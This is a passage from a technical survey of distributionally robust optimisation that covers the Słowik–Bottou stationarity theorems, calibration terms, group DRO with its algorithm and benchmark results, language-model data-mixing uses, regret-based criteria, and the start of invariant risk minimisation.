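Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, examine what still holds when the risks are not convex. Their Theorem 1 covers finitely many distributions with differentiable risks and unconstrained parameters. If θ* is a local minimum of the largest risk, then the risk under some mixture of the distributions has zero gradient at θ*. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved this under an extra regularity condition in the paper that introduced IRM.

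The proof uses a separating hyperplane. Let A be the convex hull of the risks' gradients at θ*, the set of all their weighted averages. If A contains the origin, the corresponding weights give the required mixture. If not, let u be the point of A closest to the origin. Every point x of A then satisfies ⟨u, x⟩ ≥ |u|² > 0, since otherwise a short step from u towards x would come closer to the origin. Moving a small distance from θ* in the direction −u therefore lowers every risk, including the largest, which contradicts the assumption that θ* is a local minimum.

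The argument is simple when the model has one parameter, θ. If two risks have slopes 0.3 and 0.1, reducing θ lowers both. If the slopes are 0.3 and −0.1, no change in θ lowers both, and the weights ¼ and ¾ make the weighted average of the slopes zero.

The theorem extends to an environment-level TV ball because the robust risk is the largest of the risks at the ball's finitely many vertices. The stationary mixture is an average of vertices, so it lies in the ball. The proof can use only the vertices that attain the maximum at θ*, since the others don't affect the robust risk near θ*. The stationary mixture is then also a worst case for θ*.

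### Infinitely many distributions

The convex hull of infinitely many gradients may not be closed, so it can come arbitrarily close to the origin without containing it. Suppose environment n has risk 1 + θ/n for n = 1, 2, 3, … and −1 < θ < 1, and the opponent may use any weighting. The robust risk is 1 for θ ≤ 0 and 1 + θ for θ > 0, so θ = 0 is a solution. But every mixture has a positive slope, so θ = 0 does not minimise any of them. Moving the weight to later environments brings the slope arbitrarily close to zero, but the weight on each fixed environment then also tends to zero, so the limit is not a mixture.

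Theorem 2 of Słowik and Bottou excludes this by requiring the family to be tight. The separation argument, applied to the closure of the hull, gives a sequence of mixtures whose gradients at θ* shrink to zero. Because the family is tight, Prokhorov's theorem implies that some subsequence converges weakly to a distribution. If the gradient of the loss is a bounded, continuous function of the example, its expectation at θ* under this limiting distribution is zero. The theorem also requires a Lipschitz condition in θ, so that one small step lowers all of the infinitely many risks. These conditions can hold for a data-level TV ball on bounded data, but on unbounded data the ball is not tight.

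A limiting distribution may also be hard to reproduce by reweighting a sample. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie et al., 2026) studies training under constraints that must hold for almost every example. In one of its problems, θ should be as close as possible to 1 under squared loss without exceeding x, for almost every x in [0, 1]. If values of x arbitrarily close to 0 occur, the solution is θ = 0, and the dual puts all its weight on x = 0. With a finite sample, the solution is the smallest observed x. For 1,000 examples, this is about 0.001 if x is uniform, but about 0.13 if the probability of a value below x is e^(1 − 1/x). In the second case, a million examples lower it only to about 0.07. Although the problem is convex and the ideal weighting exists, the sample may contain no points near x = 0 to put the weight on.

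### Calibration terms

An environment with noisy outcomes can have the largest risk under every model and so dominate the maximum. Słowik and Bottou therefore also treat the problem

minimise over θ the largest of R_i(θ) − c_i,

where the constant c_i is the calibration term of environment i. Theorems 1 and 2 still hold, because constants do not affect gradients.

Suppose the two hospitals' outcomes have means 0 and 1 but variances 0.1 and 2. Under squared loss, hospital 2 has the larger risk for every θ between 0 and 1, so minimising the larger risk gives θ = 1. This lowers hospital 2's risk to its minimum of 2 but raises hospital 1's to 1.1, eleven times its minimum. The calibrated criterion first subtracts each hospital's lowest achievable risk, 0.1 and 2, leaving the amount each hospital loses by sharing a model. Minimising the larger loss gives θ = 0.5 and risks of 0.35 and 2.25. Other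 choices for c_i include the variance of the outcome and a correction for small samples.

Słowik and Bottou recommend finding the best achievable performance on each subpopulation separately before any robust training. If one of these results is unacceptable, better data or a better model is needed, because a shared model of the same kind cannot do better on that subpopulation.

Their Theorem 3 is a converse to Theorem 1. If θ* is a local minimum of the risk under some mixture of the environments, it is also a local minimum of the calibrated problem with c_i = R_i(θ*). With these constants, the largest calibrated risk at θ* is 0. If a nearby θ had a lower largest calibrated risk, it would have a lower risk than θ* in every environment and hence under the mixture, which would contradict θ* being a local minimum there.

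The theorem does not require convexity, but the robust solution depends heavily on the choice of calibration terms. With equal variances and weights (0.7, 0.3), average-risk training gives θ = 0.3. Apart from the common variance, the hospitals' risks are then 0.09 and 0.49. Using these risks as calibration terms makes θ = 0.3 the robust solution as well, because hospital 2's extra error of 0.40 no longer counts in the criterion. For convex risks, giving an environment more weight corresponds to giving it a smaller calibration term. Słowik and Bottou conclude that robust optimisation moves the hard decision about which performances are acceptable into the choice of calibration terms.

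### A robust minimum that no mixture recovers

The gap between Theorems 1 and 3 is that a stationary point need not be a minimum. Słowik and Bottou illustrate it with the risks

R_1(θ) = tanh(1 + θ) + εθ² and R_2(θ) = tanh(1 − θ) + εθ².

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and the small term εθ² only ensures that each risk has a minimum. The larger risk, tanh(1 + |θ|) + εθ², is lowest at θ = 0, where it equals tanh 1 ≈ 0.762.

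At θ = 0 the slopes of the risks are 0.42 and −0.42, so only equal weights cancel them, as Theorem 1 requires. The second derivative of the equal mixture there is about −0.64 + 2ε, which is negative for ε below 0.32. For such ε, the robust solution is a local maximum of the only mixture for which it is stationary, so no weighting makes it a minimum.

For ε = 0.001, the equal mixture's risk is lowest near θ = ±3.78, where it is about 0.018. This is also the max–min value, because the lowest achievable risk is concave in the weights and symmetric in the two environments. As ε goes to 0, the max–min value goes to 0 while the min–max value stays at 0.762. Training on any fixed mixture gives a model whose risk is at least 1.01 in at least one environment. Sagawa and colleagues construct a similar case with two data points, where the worst-case loss is 0.6 for the robust model and 1.0 for a model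 trained with any reweighting.

These figures let the opponent choose any weighting. In a TV ball of radius r ≤ ½ around equal weights, the robust risk is

½(R_1 + R_2) + r |R_1 − R_2|.

At θ = 0 the two risks are equal, so the robust risk is 0.762 for every r. Far from 0, when ε is very small, the average of the risks is close to 0 and they differ by about 2, so the robust risk is about 2r. So for very small ε, θ = 0 is the global minimum only if r is at least about tanh(1)/2 ≈ 0.38. For ε = 0.001 the threshold is about 0.374. At smaller positive radii, θ = 0 is still a local minimum of the robust risk, because |R_1 − R_2| has a kink there.

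In this example, training on a fixed mixture barely changes the robust risk when the radius is small but raises it substantially when the radius is large. At r = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the robust solutions are near θ = ±3.68, with a robust risk of about 0.217. The positive solution has worst-case weights (0.6, 0.4) and is a local minimum of the risk under that mixture, but the global minimum is near −3.86. Ordinary training on the mixture could therefore return the model near −3.86, whose robust risk is also about 0.217. At r = 0.5, replacing the robust solution with the fixed mixture's global minimiser raises the robust risk from 0.762 to about 1.01.

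### What this means for neural networks

Słowik and Bottou conjecture that overparameterisation, giving a network many more parameters than it needs to fit the data, often removes the problem. They argue that if every R_i curves upward in all directions at a robust minimum, every mixture does too, which makes the stationary point a local minimum. They cite measurements showing that training usually follows paths where the loss surface is nearly flat apart from a few directions of upward curvature. They add that a definite statement would need more evidence and a formal framework.

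They also argue that common training algorithms would not find a solution like θ = 0 in the tanh example. These algorithms alternate between training on a mixture and raising the weight of the environment with the highest risk. An algorithm that started in the valley near −3.78 would raise the weight of environment 2 until that valley disappeared, then move to the valley on the other side. Theorem 1 alone therefore only partly justifies these algorithms.

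Randomisation provides another argument for the conjecture. In the tanh example, choosing between θ = 3.78 and θ = −3.78 by a coin toss gives an expected risk of 0.018 in both environments, which closes the gap. A single model can do at least as well as this random choice if the loss is convex in the predictions, as squared and cross-entropy losses are, and the model can output the average of the two models' predictions. A larger network can do this by containing both smaller networks side by side. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to prove an approximate minimax theorem for games in which both players choose neural networks and the payoff is linear in what each network represents.

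For the robust problem, the size of the remaining gap follows from the Kneser–Fan theorem. Let F be a convex set of prediction functions that contains every function the network can represent, and suppose that each member of F lies within distance ν of one of those functions. Let each risk be convex on F and change by at most M per unit of distance. Then

min–max over networks ≤ min–max over F + Mν = max–min over F + Mν ≤ max–min over networks + Mν.

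The first step replaces the best function in F with a nearby network, which raises each risk by at most Mν. The equality follows from the minimax theorem. The last step holds because the networks are a subset of F, so the max–min value over networks cannot be lower. Therefore, if q* attains the max–min value over networks, the risk of a robust network θ* under q* is within Mν of the lowest risk any network achieves under q*. This is an approximate form of Proposition 1 that does not need convexity in the parameters.

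*Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) gives a similar bound for networks trained to minimise one average loss while keeping others below set limits. Under stronger assumptions, including a strongly convex main loss, it shows that every network trained with the optimal weights nearly matches the constraint values of the best function in F, with a squared error proportional to ν. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) proves that the gap in function space is zero even for some losses that are not convex in the predictions, so the gap for networks comes from their limited capacity.

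These bounds only partly support the conjecture, because they concern global minima, which gradient descent may not reach, and because ν is hard to calculate for a given network. Finding the weights can also be unstable. Elenter and colleagues trained a classifier with fairness constraints by repeatedly adjusting the weights. After its accuracy had settled, the classifier still violated at least one constraint in 85% of the iterations.

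Overparameterisation can also make the equivalence uninformative. Once a network fits every training example, as with the six handwritten digits, the mixture weights no longer determine which model is selected. Słowik and Bottou acknowledge that regularisation then determines which of the many fitted networks training returns. They suggest treating regularisation as data augmentation, which replaces each training example with a small cloud of similar ones. If the network cannot fit all the clouds perfectly, the environments' risks stay above zero and the choice of weights matters again. But a network with too little capacity to fit the augmented data may also have too little to make ν small.

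## Group distributionally robust optimisation: the worst single environment

Group DRO chooses the parameters that minimise the largest risk among the environments:

inf over θ of [ max over i of R_i(θ) ].

The opponent may use any weighting here, so the worst case puts all the weight on the environment with the highest risk. The objective does not depend on the reference weights.

An environment-level ball gives this problem once it contains every weighting of the environments. The weighting that puts everything on environment k is at TV distance 1 − p_k from p, because that much weight has to move, so the ball contains every weighting exactly when r ≥ 1 − min_i p_i. If some environments are rare, this radius is close to 1. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) lists the group sizes in three standard datasets. The smallest group has 56 of 4,795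 training examples in Waterbirds (the bird photographs described earlier), 1,387 of 162,770 in CelebA (celebrity faces) and 1,521 of 206,175 in MultiNLI (pairs of sentences). The required radii are therefore 0.988, 0.991 and 0.993 respectively.

### From the average to the worst case

Take two environments with risks θ² and (θ − 1)² and reference weights p = (0.8, 0.2). For θ below 0.5, environment 2 has the higher risk, so the opponent moves r to it and the robust risk is

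(0.8 − r)θ² + (0.2 + r)(θ − 1)².

This expression is smallest at θ = 0.2 + r, which is the solution as long as it does not exceed 0.5. When θ is above 0.5, the opponent moves weight to environment 1 and the robust risk rises with θ, so the solution is 0.5 for every r ≥ 0.3.

| Radius r | Solution θ | Risk in environment 1 | Risk in environment 2 | Average risk under p | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
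| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 or more | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Increasing the radius from 0 to 0.1 lowers the worst risk by 0.15 and raises the average risk by only 0.01. Increasing it from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the worst risk by 0.11 and raises the average risk by 0.05.

The model reaches the group DRO solution at r = 0.3, although the ball doesn't contain every weighting until r = 0.8. Group DRO has a saddle point at θ = 0.5 with weights (0.5, 0.5), which are at distance 0.3 from p. Once the ball contains those weights, the same pair is also a saddle point of the ball problem, because the opponent has fewer alternatives than in group DRO. In general, if group DRO has a saddle point (θ*, q*), then θ* also solves the ball problem for every r ≥ TV(q*, p).

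### The training algorithm

For a neural network, computing every R_i at every step would take too long. Sagawa and colleagues therefore keep a running vector of weights q and update it from single examples (in practice, small batches). Each iteration has four steps:

1. Pick a group g uniformly at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q × loss), where the loss is that of the current model on the example and η_q is a step size.
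3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Move θ against the gradient of the loss on the example, with step size η_θ × q_g.

In the two-quadratic example, let θ = 0.2, q = (0.5, 0.5), η_q = 1 and η_θ = 0.1, and suppose each sampled loss equals the environment's risk. If the algorithm picks environment 2, its loss is 0.64 and its weight rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × e^0.64 ≈ 0.948. After normalisation the weights are (0.345, 0.655). The gradient is −1.6, so θ rises by 0.1 × 0.655 × 1.6 to about 0.305. If environment 1 comes next, its loss is 0.093, its weight rises to 0.367, and θ falls to about 0.282.

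Uniform sampling gives rare groups as many updates as common ones, and q alone determines each group's weight. An earlier algorithm by Oren and colleagues picked the group with the highest average loss at each iteration, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Updating q gradually avoids abrupt switches between groups and adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training.

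If the weights have to stay in a smaller ball, only step 3 changes. The algorithm should start from p and, whenever the normalised weights w leave the ball, replace them with the closest weighting inside it. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues, 2025) includes such a step for a general convex set of weightings, measuring closeness by KL divergence. For a TV ball, setting the derivatives of the Lagrangian to zero shows that the new q_i is the median of a·w_i, p_i and b·w_i. Two one-dimensional searches find the factors a ≤ b for which the total increase over p and the total decrease below p both equal r.

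For the four environments with p = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and r = 0.15, suppose the weights have drifted to (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4). Then a = 0.625 and b = 2.5, and the projection gives (0.25, 0.3, 0.2, 0.25), the same weights the greedy rule gave for this radius. With two environments, the projection simply caps a weight. In the two-quadratic example with r = 0.1, environment 2 may have a weight of at most 0.3. Starting from p, the first update would raise its weight from 0.2 to 0.322, so the projection caps it at 0.3 and θ moves only to 0.248.

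One could instead apply the greedy rule to current estimates of all the risks. Feoktistov and colleagues advise against computing the exact worst case early in training, when a high loss may only mean that the model has not yet learned that part of the data. Their optimiser also penalises the KL divergence from the reference weights to keep the weights from collapsing onto one group.

### What the convergence proofs cover

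For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches the optimal robust risk. They assume that the loss is non-negative, convex in θ, at most B_ℓ, and Lipschitz in θ with constant B_∇, and that θ ranges over a convex set within distance B_Θ of the origin. After T steps, the expected robust risk of the averaged parameters exceeds the optimum by at most

2m √(10 (B_Θ² B_∇² + B_ℓ² log m) / T).

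With four groups and all three constants equal to 1, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 153,000 steps. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps.

The idea behind such bounds is to compare each player with its best fixed choice in hindsight. Let A be the amount by which the modeller's total risk over the T steps exceeds that of the best single θ against the same weights. Let B be the amount by which the best single weighting would have beaten the opponent's actual weights. Write θ̄ and q̄ for the averages over the run. Because L is convex in θ and linear in q,

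max over q of L(θ̄, q) ≤ (1/T) [ Σ_t L(θ_t, q_t) + B ],

min over θ of L(θ, q̄) ≥ (1/T) [ Σ_t L(θ_t, q_t) − A ].

The second left-hand side is at most the optimal robust risk, so subtracting shows that θ̄ is within (A + B)/T of the optimum. Gradient methods keep A and B on the order of √T, which gives a rate of 1/√T. The argument works for any closed convex set of weightings, so projecting onto a TV ball preserves the rate but changes the constants.

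Without convexity, most proofs guarantee only a nearly stationary point. For losses that are smooth and Lipschitz in θ, *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* proves that a similar algorithm finds an ε-stationary point in O(ε⁻⁶) iterations. A point θ is ε-stationary if the robust risk has a subgradient of norm at most ε at some point very close to θ. The method in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ subgradient evaluations for a related problem with several data sources, but each evaluation requires an exact global maximisation for every source.

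A stationary point can have much higher risk than the global minimum. In the earlier tanh example with r = 0.1, θ = 0 is a local minimum with robust risk 0.762, while the global minimum is about 0.217. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, note that stationarity is too weak to guarantee learning even for a single neuron and a single distribution. They prove a stronger guarantee for a single neuron, whose prediction is a known increasing function, such as the rectifier max(0, t), of a weighted sum of the features. Their algorithm finds weights whose squared distance from the optimal ones is at most a constant times the worst-group loss of the optimal neuron, plus ε. The proof assumes that the features have thin tails and are well spread in every direction. None of the guarantees discussed here gives a comparable result for networks with many layers.

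### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Group DRO became well known through experiments by Sagawa and colleagues in 2019. They used datasets in which a spurious correlation lets some attribute predict the label in most training examples, and formed one group for each combination of label and attribute. In Waterbirds, the attribute is the background. In CelebA, the label is blond or dark hair, the attribute is gender, and the smallest group is blond men. In MultiNLI, the label is whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and the attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "never". The smallest of its six groups is entailment with negation. They fine-tuned ResNet50, an image network, on the first two datasets and BERT, a language model, on the third.

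The table gives test accuracy in per cent for ordinary training on the average loss and for group DRO.

| Dataset and regularisation | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
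| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard regularisation, group DRO had almost no effect on CelebA and MultiNLI. (According to the paper's text, the same was true of Waterbirds, but its figures show a gain of 17 points.) The choice of objective hardly mattered because both methods had fitted nearly every training example, so their models minimised the average and the maximum loss almost equally well.

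Strong regularisation works by preventing a perfect fit to the training data. The penalty on squared parameters was 10,000 times the usual one for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. The network then had to lose accuracy on some training examples, and the objective determined which ones. On Waterbirds, worst-group training accuracy fell to 35.7% under ordinary training but stayed at 97.5% under group DRO. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of this advantage carried over to new images. Stopping training early, after a few passes over the data, had a similar effect. For BERT, early stopping helped but a stronger penalty did not.

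Even with the strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest Waterbirds group fell by 15.4 points from training to test, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa et al. therefore added C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. This is a calibration term with a negative sign. At C = 2, it adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,486 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by about one point.

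A simpler remedy is to sample all groups equally often and minimise the average loss. After a wider search over settings, this fixed mixture reached worst-group accuracies of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, against 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. Ordinary training reached 63.7% and 47.8%, so most of group DRO's improvement came from rebalancing. On MultiNLI, however, equal sampling gave 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training, while group DRO gave 77.7%. The fixed mixture overemphasised a rare group there and lost accuracy on others, whereas group DRO's adaptive weights could fall again once a group's loss was low.

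### Later benchmarks and language models

Group DRO is still a standard baseline on these datasets. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists its worst-group accuracy as 90.6% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 69.0% on CivilComments, a set of online comments. Newer methods match or beat it when they can use the same group labels. In *SAGE* (2026), retraining only a network's last layer using group-labelled validation data reaches 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, compared with 89.9% and 88.9% for group DRO. The result depends on which data the retraining uses. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* reports 80.7% on CelebA when the last layer is retrained on training data instead.

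Language-model developers have used group DRO to choose the mixture of training text. In DoReMi, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2023, the groups are domains such as web pages or books. According to *Data Mixing Agent* (2025), DoReMi first trains a reference model on initial proportions, then trains a small proxy model with group DRO, and uses the domain weights from that run to set the full model's training mixture. The opponent maximises the proxy's excess loss over the reference model, so a domain does not gain weight merely because its text is hard to predict.

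Worst-case training therefore serves only to find a fixed mixture for the final model, so stable weights are important. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) finds that noisy domain losses can make the learned weights oscillate, so finding a stable mixture may require going through much of the corpus. *DomainPilot* (2026) puts the total computation at three times that of ordinary training and objects that DoReMi has only been shown to work at 30 billion tokens, far below the scale of commercial pretraining.

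Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, apply the idea after pretraining. Their baseline, GRPO, samples several answers to each mathematics problem and reinforces the ones that score above that problem's average. Their method sorts problems into bins by how often at least one of eight recent answers was correct. It keeps a smoothed average loss for each bin and scales each problem's contribution to the update by a weight that grows exponentially with its bin's loss.

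This opponent maximises the weighted loss plus 1/η times the entropy of the weights, where η controls how sharply the weights respond. The maximum has the closed form

(1/η) log Σ_b exp(η L_b),

where L_b is the mean loss in bin b. It lies between the largest bin loss and that loss plus (log B)/η, with B the number of bins. Up to a constant, the entropy term is a KL penalty for moving away from equal weights, so the objective resembles a KL ball more than the full set of weightings.

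They trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model on about 14,100 problems and tested them on mathematics and science benchmarks. The share of test problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts rose from 50.7% to 55.7% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 56.3% to 63.7% at 4 billion and from 62.0% to 67.6% at 8 billion. These are overall scores at each run's best checkpoint, so they do not measure worst-case performance. A smaller trial on the MATH benchmark measured accuracy in the worst group, which was 33.9% for GRPO, 37.7% for group DRO with fixed classes and 39.6% with the smoothed weights. The smoothed weights stayed spread over about 24 groups instead of 12.

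A second method in the same paper keeps the problems' weights unchanged and samples more answers for harder bins within the same total budget. It raised the overall scores by similar amounts, to 56.1%, 62.3% and 67.8%. Spending more effort on hard problems may therefore explain much of the improvement, whether or not the objective is a worst case. The bins also change as the model improves, so a guarantee for fixed environments does not apply.

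### When the noisiest environment dominates

Group DRO compares raw risks, so an environment with noisy outcomes can dominate the maximum, as in the earlier example of two hospitals with unequal variances. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, separate the noise from the rest of the risk in regression. Let f_i(x) be the mean outcome in environment i for features x, and let σ_i² be the variance of the noise around it. Under squared loss, a predictor f has risk

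R_i(f) = σ_i² + E_i [ (f_i(X) − f(X))² ].

A better predictor can reduce only the second term.

In the two-quadratic example, adding noise of variance s to environment 2 makes the two risks equal at θ = (1 + s)/2, which is the group DRO solution until s reaches 1. A variance of 0.4 moves the solution from 0.5 to 0.7, and any variance of 1 or more moves it to 1, the optimum for environment 2 alone. A TV ball limits this effect. With r = 0.1, environment 2 can have a weight of at most 0.3, and the solution stays at 0.3 for every s ≥ 0.

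One of the earlier calibration terms is the lowest risk that any predictor in the model class achieves in the environment. Subtracting it from the risk of f removes the noise and gives the regret of f. If the class contains f_i, the lowest risk is σ_i², so the regret equals the second term of the formula. In the example, minimising the largest regret gives θ = 0.5 whatever the noise.

Freni and colleagues prove that the largest regret over all mixtures of the training environments equals the largest regret in a single environment. The proof is less direct than for ordinary risk because the best predictor changes with the mixture. For a fixed predictor f, the risk is linear in the mixture weights. The lowest achievable risk is an infimum of such linear functions, so it is concave. Regret is the risk of f minus the lowest achievable risk, so it is convex, and a convex function on a polytope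 has its maximum at a vertex. When all weightings are allowed, each vertex puts all the weight on one environment.

The vertices of a smaller ball are mixtures, so the solution depends on how regret is defined. In the two-quadratic example, a mixture with weight w on environment 2 has its optimum at θ = w, and a model θ has regret (θ − w)² under that mixture. For p = (0.8, 0.2) and r = 0.1, w runs from 0.1 to 0.3. The largest regret is minimised at θ = 0.2, which is also the model that average-risk training selects. If the modeller instead subtracts each environment's own minimum and then takes the worst mixture, the solution is θ = 0.3. Both definitions give θ = 0.5 when the ball contains every weighting.

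Subtracting a different baseline can also change the result. An older criterion, the negative reward, subtracts the loss of always predicting zero. This cancels the noise too, but it subtracts more from environments with a strong signal. In the example, the adjusted risks are θ² and θ² − 2θ, and their maximum is smallest at θ = 0. The negative reward therefore favours predictions near zero rather than the compromise between environments that regret favours.

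Regret has its own drawbacks. The modeller has to estimate the lowest achievable risk in each environment, which is difficult where data are scarce. An overfitted model makes this estimate too low and the environment's regret too high. Regret also excludes errors that the chosen model class cannot avoid, even if better features would remove them. A model may therefore have low regret at a hospital with unpredictable outcomes but still have a high error rate there.

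To minimise the maximum risk, Freni and colleagues keep the splits of an ordinary random forest and recompute the predicted value in each leaf. For fixed splits, squared loss is convex in those values, so the problem avoids the difficulties of training a neural network. In a simulation with three environments, the mean integrated squared error relative to the ideal minimax function, over 100 runs, was 2.25 for their forest, 6.97 for an ordinary forest and 11.88 for a neural network trained with Sagawa's algorithm. Both minimax methods used the same criterion, and all three environments and the ideal solution were known, so the network's poor result reflects its fitting and tuning.

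### Shifts inside each group

The assumption that the distribution within each group is fixed is hardest to check for groups with little data. Two papers from 2025 add a second ambiguity set inside every group. Both use Wasserstein distance, which lets the opponent alter examples slightly instead of only reweighting the observed ones.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* lets the opponent move each example's representation in the network's second-to-last layer by up to ε/√n_g, so smaller groups get a larger radius. In Waterbirds, the radius for waterbirds on land is about eight times that for landbirds on land. Before the usual updates of q and θ, the training algorithm now also moves the representation in the direction that raises the loss. The convergence rate for convex problems is still 1/√T.

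To test this, the researchers changed the smallest group between training and test. In CelebA, the blond men had no glasses in training and all wore glasses in the test. Worst-group accuracy was 59.8% for group DRO and 72.1% for the new method, compared with 89.3% and 90.4% on the original test. On coloured handwritten digits, with the smallest group rotated by 90 degrees at test time, group DRO scored 65.9% and the new method 71.8%. On Waterbirds, with new species in the smallest group, they scored 91.7% and 93.7%. This shift lowered group DRO's accuracy by only about two points, from 94.1% on the original test with corrected labels. Without those corrections, both methods scored lower on the original test than on the shifted one, but the original test contains three mislabelled species.

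*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* lets the opponent alter the input features themselves and penalises it for the distance moved. In an experiment on the census dataset Adult, models predicted income, with six groups defined by race and income. The training data had equal numbers at each level of education, while the test data followed the natural distribution. Over ten runs, worst-group accuracy averaged 8% for ordinary training, 3% for a data-level Wasserstein method without groups, 56% for group DRO and 61% for the paper's extension of group DRO. The 5-point gain over group DRO is about as large as the standard deviation across runs, which was 4 points for group DRO and 6 for the extension. The gap was wider when the researchers varied the share of highly educated people in the test data from 10% to 90%. Group DRO then scored about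 40–45% and the extension 60–63%.

Both papers let the group weights vary without limit in their experiments, but a modeller can combine the inner sets with a TV ball on the weights. For any fixed weights, the opponent does best by choosing the worst distribution in each group separately, so the greedy rule applies to those worst-case group risks. If shifts within the four environments of the earlier example raised the risks from (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.12, 0.25, 0.6, 1.0), the robust risk at r = 0.15 would rise from 0.41 to 0.475.

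## Invariant risk minimisation: a constraint instead of a weighting

Robust learning evaluates a model by its risk under some weighting of the training environments. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed evaluating a model by whether the relation it relies on is the same in every environment. Their motivating example is a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most cows in the training data stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts, so the network can fit the data by classifying the landscape. It then fails on a cow on a beach. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in one set of photographs and 90% in another, the link between grass and cows varies, which suggests that a model should not depend on it.

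### The bilevel problem

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits the model into a representation Φ, which maps the features x to Φ(x), and a predictor w, which maps Φ(x) to a prediction. Writing w∘Φ for the two in succession, the problem is

minimise Σ_i R_i(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to: for every environment i, w minimises R_i(w′∘Φ) over all w′.

The problem is bilevel because each constraint contains its own minimisation. If w can be any function and the loss is squared error or cross-entropy, the constraints require that whenever a value of Φ(x) can occur in two environments, the mean outcome given that value is the same in both.

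The constraint can rule out a model in favour of one with higher risk in every training environment. No weighting of the environments can do this, because a model with lower risk in every environment also has lower risk under every mixture.

### A spurious feature that no weighting removes

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with one cause and one effect of the outcome Y:

X1 = noise of variance σ², Y = X1 + noise of variance σ², X2 = Y + noise of variance 1.

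The noise terms are independent and normal with mean zero. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Under squared loss, the linear predictor aX1 + bX2 has risk

σ² [(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b².

For a mixture in which σ² averages s, the risk is lowest at b = s/(s + 1) and a = 1 − b. The second environment's risk is always at least as high as the first's, so the opponent in a TV ball moves weight to the second. With equal reference weights and a radius r up to 0.5, s = 15 + 10r. The coefficient on X2 therefore rises only from 0.938 at r = 0 to 0.952 at r = 0.5, where the ball contains every weighting.

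Arjovsky and colleagues point out that calibration terms do not help, because a robust solution is still a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. Every weighting here has s between 10 and 20, so the coefficient on X2 lies between 0.909 and 0.952.

IRM requires the regression to be the same in both environments. Regressing Y on X2 alone gives a coefficient of 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second, and the regression on both features also varies. The regression on X1 alone has coefficient 1 in both, so the IRM solution is a = 1 and b = 0, with risk σ². The table gives the risks of three predictors in the training environments and in two new ones.

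| Predictor | Coefficient on X2 | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 | σ² = 0.1 | σ² = 20, noise in X2 of variance 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk (r = 0) | 0.938 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 88.0 |
| TV-robust (r = 0.5) | 0.952 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 90.7 |
| IRM | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 20 |

In the last column, X2 is a poor measurement of Y, and the robust predictor's risk is more than four times that of IRM. But IRM's risk is more than ten times the robust predictor's in the first training environment and 21 times in the second. At σ² = 20, the invariant predictor is better only if the variance of the noise in X2 exceeds 22. If that variance stays at 1, the robust predictor is better for every σ² above 0.91. Arjovsky and colleagues describe robust learning as working for interpolations of the training environments and IRM as working for all σ. But in this example the robust predictor also extrapolates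 well to large σ, and IRM's advantage comes from changes in X2 that neither training environment contained.

### The penalty form

The bilevel problem is hard to solve directly. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w as the number 1, lets Φ be the whole predictor and replaces the constraint with a penalty:

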